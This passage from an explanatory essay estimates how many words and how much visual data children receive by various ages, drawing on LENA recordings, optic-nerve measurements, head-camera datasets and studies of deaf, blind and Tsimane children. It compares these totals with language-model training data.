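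This estimate leaves out some of the speech around the child, although *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes it as counting all of it, including overheard speech. LENA's adult word count includes speech addressed to other people, within about ten feet of the child according to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, but it excludes other children, television and any speech that overlaps with another sound. Human transcribers following LENA's guide are also supposed to skip noisy and overlapping speech, even when they can understand it, according to *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss*.

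### How accurate LENA is

The LENA Foundation tested its own system on 70 hours of recordings and found that it agreed with human transcribers on 82% of adult speech. An independent test by Cristia, Lavechin and colleagues (2020), reported in *A thorough evaluation of the Language Environment Analysis (LENA) system*, had less favorable results. They took short clips at random from all-day recordings, and their annotators did not see LENA's output. For word counts, they compared LENA with human transcripts of 591 two-minute clips from 39 children in the United States, Canada and England.

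The two counts had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. LENA undercounted by an average of one word per clip. At 1,080 words an hour, a two-minute clip has 36 words, so the error is about 3%. An earlier review that Cristia and colleagues cite found a similar correlation, 0.79, but an average overcount of about 14%.

LENA's counts were much less accurate for single clips. In clips where an adult spoke, they were off by an average of 124%, including both overestimates and underestimates. One count was 211 words too low and another was 157 too high. LENA also recognised a woman's voice for only 32% of the time that annotators heard one, and 40% of what it labelled as a woman was something else. Human annotators also disagree, but one typically finds 71% of the women's speech that another has marked.

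LENA's low average error therefore depends on missed speech and false detections roughly cancelling out. This makes LENA suitable for estimating averages over many days and children, but not for counting the words in one conversation.

The annotations also allow a rough check on the hourly rate without LENA's word counter. Adults spoke, with nobody talking over them, for just under 13% of the sampled time, or about 460 seconds an hour. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes 0.4 seconds per word, which gives about 1,150 words an hour. Including other children, electronic voices and overlapping speech raises the share to 21% and the rate to about 1,900 words an hour. The lower rate is close to Gilkerson and colleagues' average, and the higher to Patel's 2,000.

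Home visits give higher rates than all-day recordings, even though Frank's figure covers only speech to the child and LENA's covers all clear adult speech nearby. That would be impossible if both measured the same children during the same hours. The visit rates are probably higher because the family is awake and together during a visit, while an all-day recording includes naps, car journeys and long silences. People may also talk more when an observer is present.

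### Patel's 2,000 words an hour

The following table holds each rate constant up to the age shown. The first and last rows are the rough lower and upper bounds Frank gave in 2023.

| Assumed rate of language input | By age 3 | By age 12 | By age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower bound, 100,000 words a month | 3.6 million | 14 million | 22 million |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, 13,000 words a day | 14 million | 57 million | 85 million |
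| Frank's typical child, 561,000 words a month | 20 million | 81 million | 121 million |
| Patel, 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day | 35 million | 140 million | 210 million |
| Frank's upper bound, 1 million words a month | 36 million | 144 million | 216 million |

Patel's hourly rate is 1.3 times Frank's typical rate and almost twice Gilkerson and colleagues' average. Over a sixteen-hour day, it comes to 973,000 words a month, almost exactly Frank's upper bound. A child who heard that much speech would be in about the top sixth of Frank's distribution. Patel says his figure covers what a person "hears and sees", so it includes reading as well as speech. It is a reasonable average up to adulthood for somebody who reads a fair amount, but it would be too high for a typical toddler.

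Some of the difference comes from how many waking hours each estimate assumes. Dupoux assumes 9 for infants, Frank 12, and Hart and Risley about 14, while Patel's rate and total imply 16. The same hourly rate can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying a rate from a lively home visit by 16 hours is especially risky.

*AI Learning Efficiency* gives an upper limit on the number of words a child could hear. An adult who talked to a child at 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, without a break, would say 105 million words in four years. By Frank's estimate, a typical child hears 27 million in that time.

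Current papers mostly stay within these limits, but they can use the same number for different ages. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early development. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses 10, 30 and 50 million as low, middle and high values, and 100 million for early adolescence. Frank's approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three comes from multiplying his figure of a million words a month by 36 months.

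The figure of 100 million words is easy to misuse because it is an upper estimate for a twelve-year-old. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) explains that the BabyLM organisers took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded the top of that range up. A child hearing 13,000 words a day wouldn't reach 100 million until age 21.

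These differences matter less for the data gap than for child psychology. If a token is three quarters of a word, Frank's typical child has received 161 million tokens by age 18. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion, about 93,000 times as many. The ratio is 520,000 with Frank's lower bound for the child and 52,000 with his upper bound.

### Which words to count

Researchers distinguish speech addressed to the child, or child-directed speech, from all speech within earshot. To convert between the two, Dupoux assumed that 62% to 64% of the speech an infant hears is child-directed. On that assumption, Frank's 1,537 child-directed words an hour would mean about 2,400 words an hour including overheard speech. Dupoux combined four studies that had measured different things, and advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

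*A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, a later comparison of 69 children aged 2 to 36 months in several countries, suggests that a smaller share of the speech children hear is addressed to them. In every group, children heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to themselves, so counting overheard speech would more than double the total.

The count also depends on how overheard speech is defined. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) made all-day recordings of 24 children aged 6 to 58 months among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. Including background speech, overlapping speech and sounds that were not words gave four times as much input as counting only clear speech nearby. Because the larger figure includes sounds that were not words,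 the true total is probably between the two.

Word counts also leave out a lot of speech from other children. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, notes that most research has focused on adults, although children around the world spend much of their time with siblings and classmates. Leaving out television is easier to justify. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) argues that words from television may matter less than a parent's, because parents point, share the child's attention and talk about things the child can see.

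A recorder also picks up speech that the child ignores, and none of these totals excludes it. A language model processes every token in its corpus, so the closest human equivalent would be the words a child attends to. If children ignored half of what they heard, counting only the rest would double the data gap.

Repetition also complicates the count. Feng and colleagues transcribed video from cameras that children wore at home. The largest transcript from one family has 725,600 tokens but only about 19,000 distinct ones, so each appears 38 times on average. Counting only the distinct words would still be wrong, because all long texts repeat common words and a child can still learn something from hearing "shoes" in a new situation.

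Sentences spoken to children also tend to be short. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* found an average of 4.5 tokens per sentence in CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, compared with 15.1 in the text used to train its models. For the same number of words, a child therefore gets more sentences than a model does, but simpler ones.

Reading could change an adult's total more than any of this. Frank assumed in 2023 that a keen reader reads two or three 100,000-word books a week, adding about 10 million words a year. This brings his upper bound for a literate twenty-year-old to 400 million words. On his blog, Babies Learning Language, he had earlier assumed one book a week from the age of ten, or about 5 million words a year. At 250 words a minute, reading two and a half books a week takes nearly 17 hours. Most teenagers don't read that many books, though messages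 and websites also count. A teenager who read one book a month would add 1.2 million words a year, far fewer than they hear.

### The thirty-million-word gap

Hart and Risley's study is best known for the "30-million-word gap" between rich and poor children. Children in its richest group heard about 1,500 more words an hour than those in its poorest, which comes to 32 million words over four years of 5,200 waking hours each. Linguistic Discovery's *How much should you talk to your toddler?* questions whether the gap exists. The poorest group had only six families, and the same multiplication would have magnified a small difference in how freely they talked in front of an observer.

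Sperry and colleagues tested the claim with 42 children aged 18 to 48 months and did not find the gap. The amount of speech varied widely within each social class. They also found that counting only the main caregiver's speech lowered the totals of poorer children most, because more people tended to talk around them.

Larger studies suggest that the answer depends on which speech is counted. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 40,000 hours of LENA recordings from 12 countries. The children were 2 to 48 months old and lived in cities, farming villages and communities that both farm and forage. The mother's education did not significantly predict how much adults talked near the child, either in the full sample or in its North American part.

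Bergelson and colleagues counted adult vocalisations per hour, meaning separate stretches of speech, so the total number of words cannot be determined from their study. They also could not separate speech to the child from other speech, because no automatic tool does so accurately enough. In an earlier study of 61 North American homes, annotators made this distinction by hand, and Bergelson and colleagues (2019) found more child-directed speech in homes where the mother had more education.

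Two meta-analyses that the 2023 study cites show the same pattern. In hand-annotated recordings, social class correlated at 0.34 with speech addressed to infants but only 0.09 with all speech. In LENA studies, the correlation with adult talk was 0.19, or 0.12 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. At a correlation of 0.1, social class accounts for about 1% of the variation between children.

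By contrast, *The education word gap emerges by 18months*, a recent Australian study, reports a difference between more and less educated families on LENA's count. Some gap in directed speech is therefore likely, though probably not a gap of 30 million words in everything a child hears. Even Hart and Risley's averages differ by a factor of only 3.5, which would barely affect a comparison with a machine trained on trillions of tokens.

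### Children whom adults seldom address

If children in some communities learn to talk from much less speech, the usual totals overstate how much a person needs. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* cites work by Shneidman, who found an almost tenfold difference in the proportion of child-directed speech between children under three in Chicago and Yucatec Maya children of the same age in Mexico.

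Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues, in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (2019), observed Tsimane families at intervals through the day. People spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking one-to-one with children under four. At 0.4 seconds a word, one minute of speech contains 150 words. Twelve such hours a day would add up to about 2 million words by age three, a tenth of the total for Frank's typical child.

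Children in such communities still grow up to speak their language competently, as *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* emphasises, so children don't need 20 million directed words by age three to learn a language. It is less clear that 2 million are enough, because these children also hear adults talking to one another and spend much of the day with other children. A tenfold difference in directed speech therefore doesn't imply a tenfold difference in total speech heard. For the Tsimane, that total is uncertain, as Scaff and colleagues' fourfold range shows.

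Frank's lower bound of 100,000 words a month comes from North American research, not from these communities. He argues that even a five-year-old who has heard only about 6 million words can learn the rules of a new board game. If that is right, the data gap for such a child is about ten times as large as for one near his upper bound. But he combines an estimate of the lowest input with an observation about children in general, and he cites no group of children in which researchers measured both the words heard and the ability to learn such rules.

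### Deaf people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even 200 million tokens are more than a person needs. He says deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer language tokens and are still fully general intelligences. He does not say how much sign language he is counting, and he cites no measurement. LENA cannot measure signing because it detects only sound.

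Sign languages have their own vocabularies and grammars, so a fair count should treat signs as language tokens. In *A comparison of sign language and spoken language* (1972), Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found that signers produced about half as many signs per second as speakers produced words, yet expressed ideas at about the same rate. One sign can include information, such as direction or manner, that English expresses in several words. Counting each sign as one English word would therefore understate a signer's input by about half.

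Suppose a deaf child with signing parents receives signs at half the rate at which Frank's typical child hears words. By 18, the child would have received about 60 million signs, not counting reading. That is under a third of Patel's 200 million, but it carries as much content as about 120 million words. The child would miss some signing between other people because, as a commenter in *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* observes, a person has to be looking to receive a sign. Patel's "far less" may well be true of the number of tokens, but the difference in content could be small.

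More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born. Unless the family learns to sign or a device gives the child enough access to speech, the child may receive little usable language for years.

The age at which a child starts learning a first language has lasting effects. In *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had signed from birth, from the age of four to six, or after twelve. All had at least 30 years of experience with American Sign Language. The later they had started, the worse they did on its complex word forms, though late starters handled basic word order well.

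In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (2002), Rachel Mayberry and colleagues found that the harm extends to languages learned later. They tested deaf adults on English grammar. Those who had signed from early childhood did about as well as hearing people who had first learned another spoken language, while those with little language in early childhood did much worse.

These results support Patel only for deaf people who had a language they could see from the start. For the others, decades of later input did not make up for the missing early years, so a count of lifetime tokens omits an important factor, which is when the tokens arrive. Human efficiency at learning language depends on getting some accessible language early in life, though nobody knows how much is needed.

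### How far to trust each figure

The grades below rate how well each figure measures what people receive. "Usable" means the true value is probably within a factor of about three of the figure.

| Measurement | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear adult speech near English-speaking children under four, averaged over many days | Solid | LENA's errors largely cancel, and annotated speaking time gives a similar rate |
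| LENA's word count for one short clip | Weak | The average error is 124% in clips with adult speech |
| A typical American child's total by age three, 14 to 35 million words | Usable | Assumed waking hours and the treatment of overheard speech both shift it |
| Speech a typical child hears by 12 or 18 | Usable | It extends rates from the first four years |
| Words a person reads by adulthood | Weak | Frank's figures assume a reading habit |
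| A 30-million-word gap between rich and poor children | Weak | It relies on six poor families, and Sperry and colleagues did not find it |
| A small link between parents' education and all nearby adult talk | Solid | Two meta-analyses and the 1,001-child study all find a weak link or none |
| Total speech heard by Tsimane children | Weak | The definition of input changes it fourfold |
| Frank's lower bound of 100,000 words a month | Weak | It does not come from the communities with the least directed speech |
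| Language tokens that deaf people receive | Weak | Patel gives no count, and signs and words are not equivalent units |
| Lasting harm from late access to a first language | Solid | Studies of both signing and English find it after decades of later experience |

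## Counting what a child sees

By the age of three, a child has been awake for about 12,000 hours. A language model trained only on text gets no visual data, so counting what the child sees in that time can reverse the data gap. The best-known advocate of counting vision is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who left to found the company AMI. He argues that a small child has already taken in at least as much data as the largest language model, and that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works.

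### LeCun's calculation

LeCun explained his calculation in a March 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) derives the 20 megabytes from a million nerve fibres in each eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second.

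16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

LeCun counted the machine's text as 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish that text, yet the child has received more than 50 times as many bytes.

At a conference in Paris in 2026, LeCun gave a much lower figure for the child's visual data. He put it and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His formula gives 1.15 × 10^14 bytes if each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten. He had also raised his figure for text fivefold, so the child no longer had more data. He still drew much the same conclusion, but now stressed that the child's data is video and so shows how the world works.

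### Measuring the optic nerve

One byte a second is much closer to what experiments suggest. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed the retinas short films of natural motion, 60 to 100 times each. A cell's firing changes during a film and also differs somewhat between showings. The researchers subtracted the variation between showings, which is noise, and counted the rest as information.

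The cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres, and the total came to 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres. Koch and colleagues compared its likely rate to that of an Ethernet connection, which Kram (2006), in *Les chercheurs de Penn calculent combien l'oeil indique au cerveau*, gives as 10 million bits a second.

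This human figure is based on the assumptions that our fibres carry as much information as a guinea pig's and that the cells signal independently. Koch and colleagues point out that the cells' signals partly overlap, which would make the true total lower.

LeCun's original 10 bytes a second is close to the most a fibre could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that very strong stimuli can make the fibres fire 50 spikes a second, each carrying about 2 bits, which is 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, a second. The guinea pig cells averaged only 3 to 10 spikes a second in response to natural scenes.

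*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses LeCun's higher figure of 10^15 bytes. The review also puts the human retina at 10 million bits a second, which would give a four-year-old about an eighth as much data, even with both eyes counted in full.

Counting at an earlier point in the visual system gives far larger totals. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a web essay, treats each eye as a 576-megapixel camera taking one picture a second, or about 13 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones, the cells responsible for colour and fine detail, can send 1.6 billion bits a second from one eye. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts at the light-sensitive cells and reaches 153 petabytes of visual data by age 30. After readers objected that most of this data never leaves the eye, a revised estimate in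 the discussion used 10 million bits a second, excluded sleep, and came to 0.78 petabytes. The optic nerve is the better place to count because the brain can only learn from what reaches it.

### Comparing twelve years of vision with text

Knoche corrected LeCun's sum and extended it to age twelve. He used 10 million bits a second for one eye and added only a fifth for the other, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. He took twelve years to contain about 200 million waking seconds:

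12 million bits a second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 300 terabytes.

The extra fifth is a guess. Counting the second eye in full would raise the total by two thirds.

Text can also be counted in two ways. A computer might store each token as 16 bits. But English is predictable, so a reader who has seen the text so far learns only about one bit from each new character, or about 4 bits per token at four characters to a token. These choices produce very different ratios at age twelve.

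| Rate for vision | Text | Vision as a multiple of text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's in 2024 | 10 trillion tokens, as stored | 170 |
| LeCun's in 2024 | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 43 |
| Koch and colleagues' | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 4 |
| Koch and colleagues' | 40 trillion tokens, information content | 15 |

Using a corpus the size of a recent open model's cuts the ratio from 170 to 43. The measured rate for the optic nerve then brings it down to 4, and counting only the information in the text raises it again to 15. (The first two ratios simply triple LeCun's total for four years. With 200 million waking seconds, they would be 200 and 50.)

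Knoche prefers 15, which is the most consistent of the four because it uses information content for both vision and text. But it still counts vision more generously than text. The estimate of one bit per character leaves out everything a reader could predict from the preceding text, but Koch and colleagues looked for patterns in each cell's firing over at most 40 milliseconds, so their estimate counts a familiar sight, such as a bedroom wall, as new information every morning.

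### Why raw bits mislead

Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection when he interviewed LeCun, suggesting that a byte of text may contain more information than a byte of vision because language is already compressed. LeCun replied that most of our knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world, which is much richer than anything language can express. According to Le's summary, LeCun also holds that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A self-supervised model learns to predict one part of the data from another, which is impossible if the parts are unrelated.

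The number of bytes isn't a good measure of experience, even though redundancy may well help a child learn. A thousand nearly identical views of a falling cup still show only one fall. The number also depends on the recording format. One of the head-mounted cameras described below records 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Uncompressed, at three bytes a pixel, that is 28 megabytes a second. This is over 20 times the estimated output of a human retina, but it doesn't mean the camera sees more than the child wearing it.

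Another problem with estimates based on pixels is that people see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, using a small part of the retina called the fovea. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by fixing your eye on one letter of a page and checking how many letters on each side you can still recognise. The optic nerve figure already allows for much of this because much detail is lost within the retina.

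People act on far less information than their eyes deliver. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for many other activities, from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 18 for memorising a shuffled pack of cards. The rates for reading and object recognition reach 30 to 50 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only distinctions that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

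At 10 bits a second, twelve years of waking life come to 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 6 × 10^13 bits, 30,000 times as much as the child received. But this compares the child's data after filtering with the model's data before filtering. The 70-billion-parameter version's parameters take up only about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, so they can retain at most about a fiftieth of the text. Dividing this maximum by the child's 2 × 10^9 bits reduces the ratio to 560.

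The limit of 10 bits a second also probably doesn't apply to everything a child learns. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious visual learning may involve very little information. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, so the lines they saw covered a range of orientations of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. A kitten that learned this range perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this figure measures what the kitten learned rather than how much it had to see, and a short conclusion can take a lot of evidence to reach. Bob, in the earlier coin example, needed 80 tosses to become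 as confident as Ann, though he learned only roughly how often one coin lands heads.

A child's brain may therefore use anywhere from 10 bits to 10 million bits of visual data a second, and no measurement narrows this range much.

### Counting images instead of bits

Counting images avoids having to estimate how many bits each one contains. The eye rests briefly on one spot and then jumps to another, and each rest is called a fixation. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated how many fixations people make as they grow up. They used earlier measurements of children looking at pictures, which gave 2.56 fixations a second at ages four to six, and extrapolated to 3.42 for adults. Multiplying these rates by waking time gives 779 million fixations by ages 13 to 15.

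The researchers compared these numbers with how well people and models recognise objects. In two experiments, 94 children and six adults identified objects in noisy or distorted pictures. The youngest children knew fewer of the objects, but degrading the pictures lowered their performance only slightly more than it lowered the adults'. SWAG, an image model trained on 3.6 billion images shown twice each, got about 65% of the harder pictures right, as did the 13- to 15-year-olds.

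Successive fixations often land on almost the same view, so Huber and colleagues also tried counting a new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute. The totals below assume 250 million waking seconds by about age 14.

| A new image counts | Images seen by about 14 | SWAG's multiple, counting repeats | SWAG's multiple, distinct images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every fixation | 779 million | 9 | 5 |
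| Every second | 250 million | 29 | 14 |
| Every eight seconds | 31 million | 230 | 115 |
| Every minute | 4 million | 1,700 | 860 |

Huber and colleagues think the most plausible comparisons assume that a child sees one image a second when SWAG's repeats are counted, and one every eight seconds when only its distinct images are. By these counts, SWAG saw 29 and 115 times as many images as a child, far below the ratios in the tens of thousands found by counting words. BiT-M came even closer to children. It was trained on 14 million distinct images and was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, who has seen about the same number if we count one every eight seconds. But BiT-M was trained on its images many times over, and counting those repeats removes most of its advantage over other models.

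The researchers also compared children with two older models that had processed about as many images as a four- to six-year-old has seen, by the more generous counts. The models were 15% to 30% less robust. Children therefore have a real advantage at this task, but the results cover only one visual skill and models available by 2022.

Even a perfect count of images would leave out how children look at things. Toddlers see a few objects over and over, and *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study of infants at mealtimes, proposes that this repetition helps them generalise. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used recordings of where toddlers and adults looked to train image models. The models' ability to recognise objects depended strongly on how long each look lasted and only weakly on total looking time. Toddlers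 looked longer at objects they were holding, so a child playing with one toy may learn more than a count of separate glances would suggest.

### What head-mounted cameras have recorded

Researchers can sample what a child sees by attaching a small camera to the child's head. An early collection by Fausey and colleagues had 143 hours of video, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). The two main collections today are SAYCam and BabyView.

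SAYCam followed three children, known as S, A and Y, for about two years each. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives 221, 141 and 137 hours of video for them, or about 500 in all. Later papers give lower totals, with 478 hours in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), 472 in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) and about 400 in *EgoBabyVLM*. BabyView has more children but less video from each. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes 868 hours from 34 children and about 100 hours from a preschool.

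At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, the recordings cover the following shares of the children's lives.

| Recordings | Ages | Hours | Share of waking time at those ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam, child S | 6 to 30 months | 221 | 2.8% |
| SAYCam, all three children | 6 to 32 months | about 500 | 1.9% |
| BabyView, one child | 9 to 30 months | 132 | 1.9% |
| BabyView, all 34 children at home | 5 to 36 months | 868 | 0.25% |

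The last share is calculated as if every child took part for the whole period, so the true share for the time they took part is probably higher. BabyView's 868 hours equal about eleven weeks of one child's waking life. The collections that researchers call "a child's visual experience" are small samples of that experience.

Families also influence what the sample contains. SAYCam's organisers asked parents for about two hours of video a week and encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). BabyView's home videos usually last several minutes, so they may favour activities that parents thought worth filming. A head camera also shows only roughly where the child is looking, because it follows the head and not the eyes. The mealtime study cites evidence that 80% of children's gaze falls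 within 20 degrees of the centre of the image.

The recordings' audio is less reliable than their video. BabyView's camera has better audio than SAYCam's, but automatic transcription still makes about 35 errors per 100 words, according to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025). Speech also accompanies only some of what children see. BabyVLM-V2 cut SAYCam into clips that each matched one utterance, which left 138 of the 478 hours.

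### People who cannot see

Byrnes objects to explaining human intelligence by the amount of sensory data people receive. He thinks, though he hasn't checked, that more than 99% of that data is visual. Yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people, who by his estimate receive less than 0.5% of the usual data. He suggests adding both groups to any table that compares people with language models.

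It is uncertain how much information the senses other than vision supply. Xie and Alanwar report estimates from the 1980s of 10 million bits a second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. At these rates, vision supplies about 89% of the total, and a blind child still receives 2.4 × 10^14 bits by age twelve, 1.5 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. If vision's share is instead Byrnes's 99%, the blind child receives at most a seventh as much as the text contains. Nearly all of the difference comes from touch, and Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate of its total.

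One reply is that touch can partly substitute for sight. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which researchers turned a camera's picture into a pattern on the backs of blind people, who learned to see with it. If hands and skin can teach a child about space and objects, the success of blind people shows that sensory experience needn't come through the eyes, not that it is unimportant. LeCun could accept this, since he told Fridman that intelligence must be grounded in some reality, possibly a simulated one. But touch seems to be enough with perhaps a tenth of the data, so most of the bits in his calculation can't be necessary for general intelligence.

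Language may substitute for sight as well. In the studies Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ most about colour. They also understand why objects have the colours they do as well as sighted people do. Blind children can learn from what sighted people have seen and described, so a count of a blind child's own sensory input leaves out some of the experience behind what the child knows. The same is true of a language model, because sighted people wrote most of its training text. If we count sighted people's experience for the child, we should count it for the model too.

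The case of deafblind people is harder to interpret. Byrnes cites no study of people who could neither see nor hear from birth, and Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. As with deaf children, early access to language may matter more than the total amount of data.

How much visual data to count therefore depends on the skill. A teenager learning to drive relies on years of seeing, so a comparison with a self-driving car should include those years. Including them is much harder to justify for mathematics or conversation, which blind people learn without sight. Adding 300 terabytes of vision to the human side to explain why people need so few words mostly adds data that some people manage without.

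### Reliability of the visual figures

"Usable" again means that the true value is probably within a factor of about three.

| Measurement | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 waking hours by age four | Solid | It implies 11 hours a day, close to the 11.5 that Huber and colleagues use for infants |
| 10 bytes a second per optic nerve fibre | Weak | This is near a fibre's maximum, well above its rate for natural scenes |
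| 6 to 13 bits a second per guinea pig cell | Solid | Koch and colleagues measured it directly, with repeated films |
| 10 million bits a second from a human retina | Weak | It scales up from guinea pigs, and Xie and Alanwar trust such estimates only to a factor of ten |
| 2.4 × 10^15 bits of vision by age twelve | Weak | It adds a guess about the second eye to the uncertain rate for the first |
| 10 bits a second for deliberate tasks | Usable | Many tasks give similar rates, though reading and object recognition are faster |
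| 10 bits a second as a limit on all learning | Weak | Nobody has measured how much people learn unconsciously |
| 779 million fixations by ages 13 to 15 | Usable | It applies the rate from a picture-viewing task to all waking life |
| Distinct images seen by about 14 | Weak | The four counting rules differ by a factor of almost 190 |
| Hours of video in SAYCam and BabyView | Solid | Published totals for SAYCam range only from about 400 to about 500 hours |
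| Head-camera video as a record of a childhood | Weak | It covers less than 3% of waking time, and families choose much of what to film |
| Vision's share of all sensory data, 89% to over 99% | Weak | The share left for a blind child depends on an estimate for touch from the 1980s |

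## Measuring what is innate and what is already learned

When someone learns a new skill from a few examples, a test can measure how many examples they needed but not where their priors came from. Suppose a four-month-old seems surprised when a toy vanishes behind a screen. Her expectation that objects last may be innate or learned. At nine waking hours a day, she has already been awake for more than 1,000 hours, and by Gilkerson and colleagues' average she has heard about 1.6 million words.

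Whether the expectation is innate or learned doesn't matter in Chollet's formula, but it does matter for the data gap. If evolution supplied it, the child's data stays small. If she learned it, those 1,000 hours count as part of her data.

Frank distinguishes two kinds of theory about innate help. Infants may start with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or with constraints on learning that let such knowledge emerge quickly. An infant with only the constraints still needs data, but less, and is hard to tell apart from one who simply learns fast.

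### Four kinds of test

Most of the evidence comes from looking times. A researcher shows an infant an ordinary event and one that breaks a rule, such as a ball floating in midair, and measures how long the infant looks at each. A longer look at the floating ball suggests that the infant expected it to fall. But the infant may also look longer just because the ball looks new, as OneNeuro (2024), a Johns Hopkins research programme, explains. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies and found that looking new and breaking an expectation independently affect how long infants look. Infants therefore do have expectations about the world, but a long look in any one experiment could have either cause. The method also cannot show where an expectation came from.

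Newborns are useful to test because they have had little opportunity to learn, but they see poorly, tire quickly and can do very little. An innate ability may also appear only later, as teeth do, so a newborn's failure doesn't prove that an older child learned the skill.

Researchers can control an animal's experience completely, which nobody can do with a child. If an animal recognises something it has never seen before, it can't have learned to do so by seeing it. If the animal fails to recognise it, the result is harder to interpret, because some innate abilities may be lost without ordinary experience. Results from animals also may not apply to people.

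Surgery sometimes gives sight to people blind since birth, and doctors can ask them what they see. But these patients already have years of experience with touch and language, and their visual systems may have changed during the years without use.

### Faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu reported in 1975 that newborns with a median age of nine minutes followed a moving drawing of a face further than a scrambled face or a blank outline. Johnson and colleagues repeated the finding in two maternity hospitals with infants in their first hour of life (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991).

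This behaviour is well established, but it may not be specific to faces. Newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half. In one experiment, they preferred a pattern that did not look like a face but was placed high in the display to a face-like pattern placed low. According to the review *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, contrast, brightness and fineness of detail affect what newborns look at.

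The preference for faces also fades and later returns. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies with still pictures find no preference between one and three months, but find it consistently after three and a half months. Belteki, Hessels and colleagues (2025) tested 1,585 infants aged four to seven months and found that the preference was present at every age and strengthened considerably up to six months. By then infants have seen faces every day, so much of the later preference could be learned.

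Two experiments tested this by raising monkeys without letting them see faces. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita raised ten macaques for 6 to 24 months with carers who wore masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of objects and could tell one face from another, whether human or monkey. He then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had great difficulty with faces of the other.

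Michael Arcaro and colleagues got a different result in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017). They raised three macaques without letting them see faces, and scanned their brains. Macaques normally develop patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. These three did not, although they developed patches for other categories, including hands, which they saw all the time. When shown pictures, they also looked more at hands than at faces.

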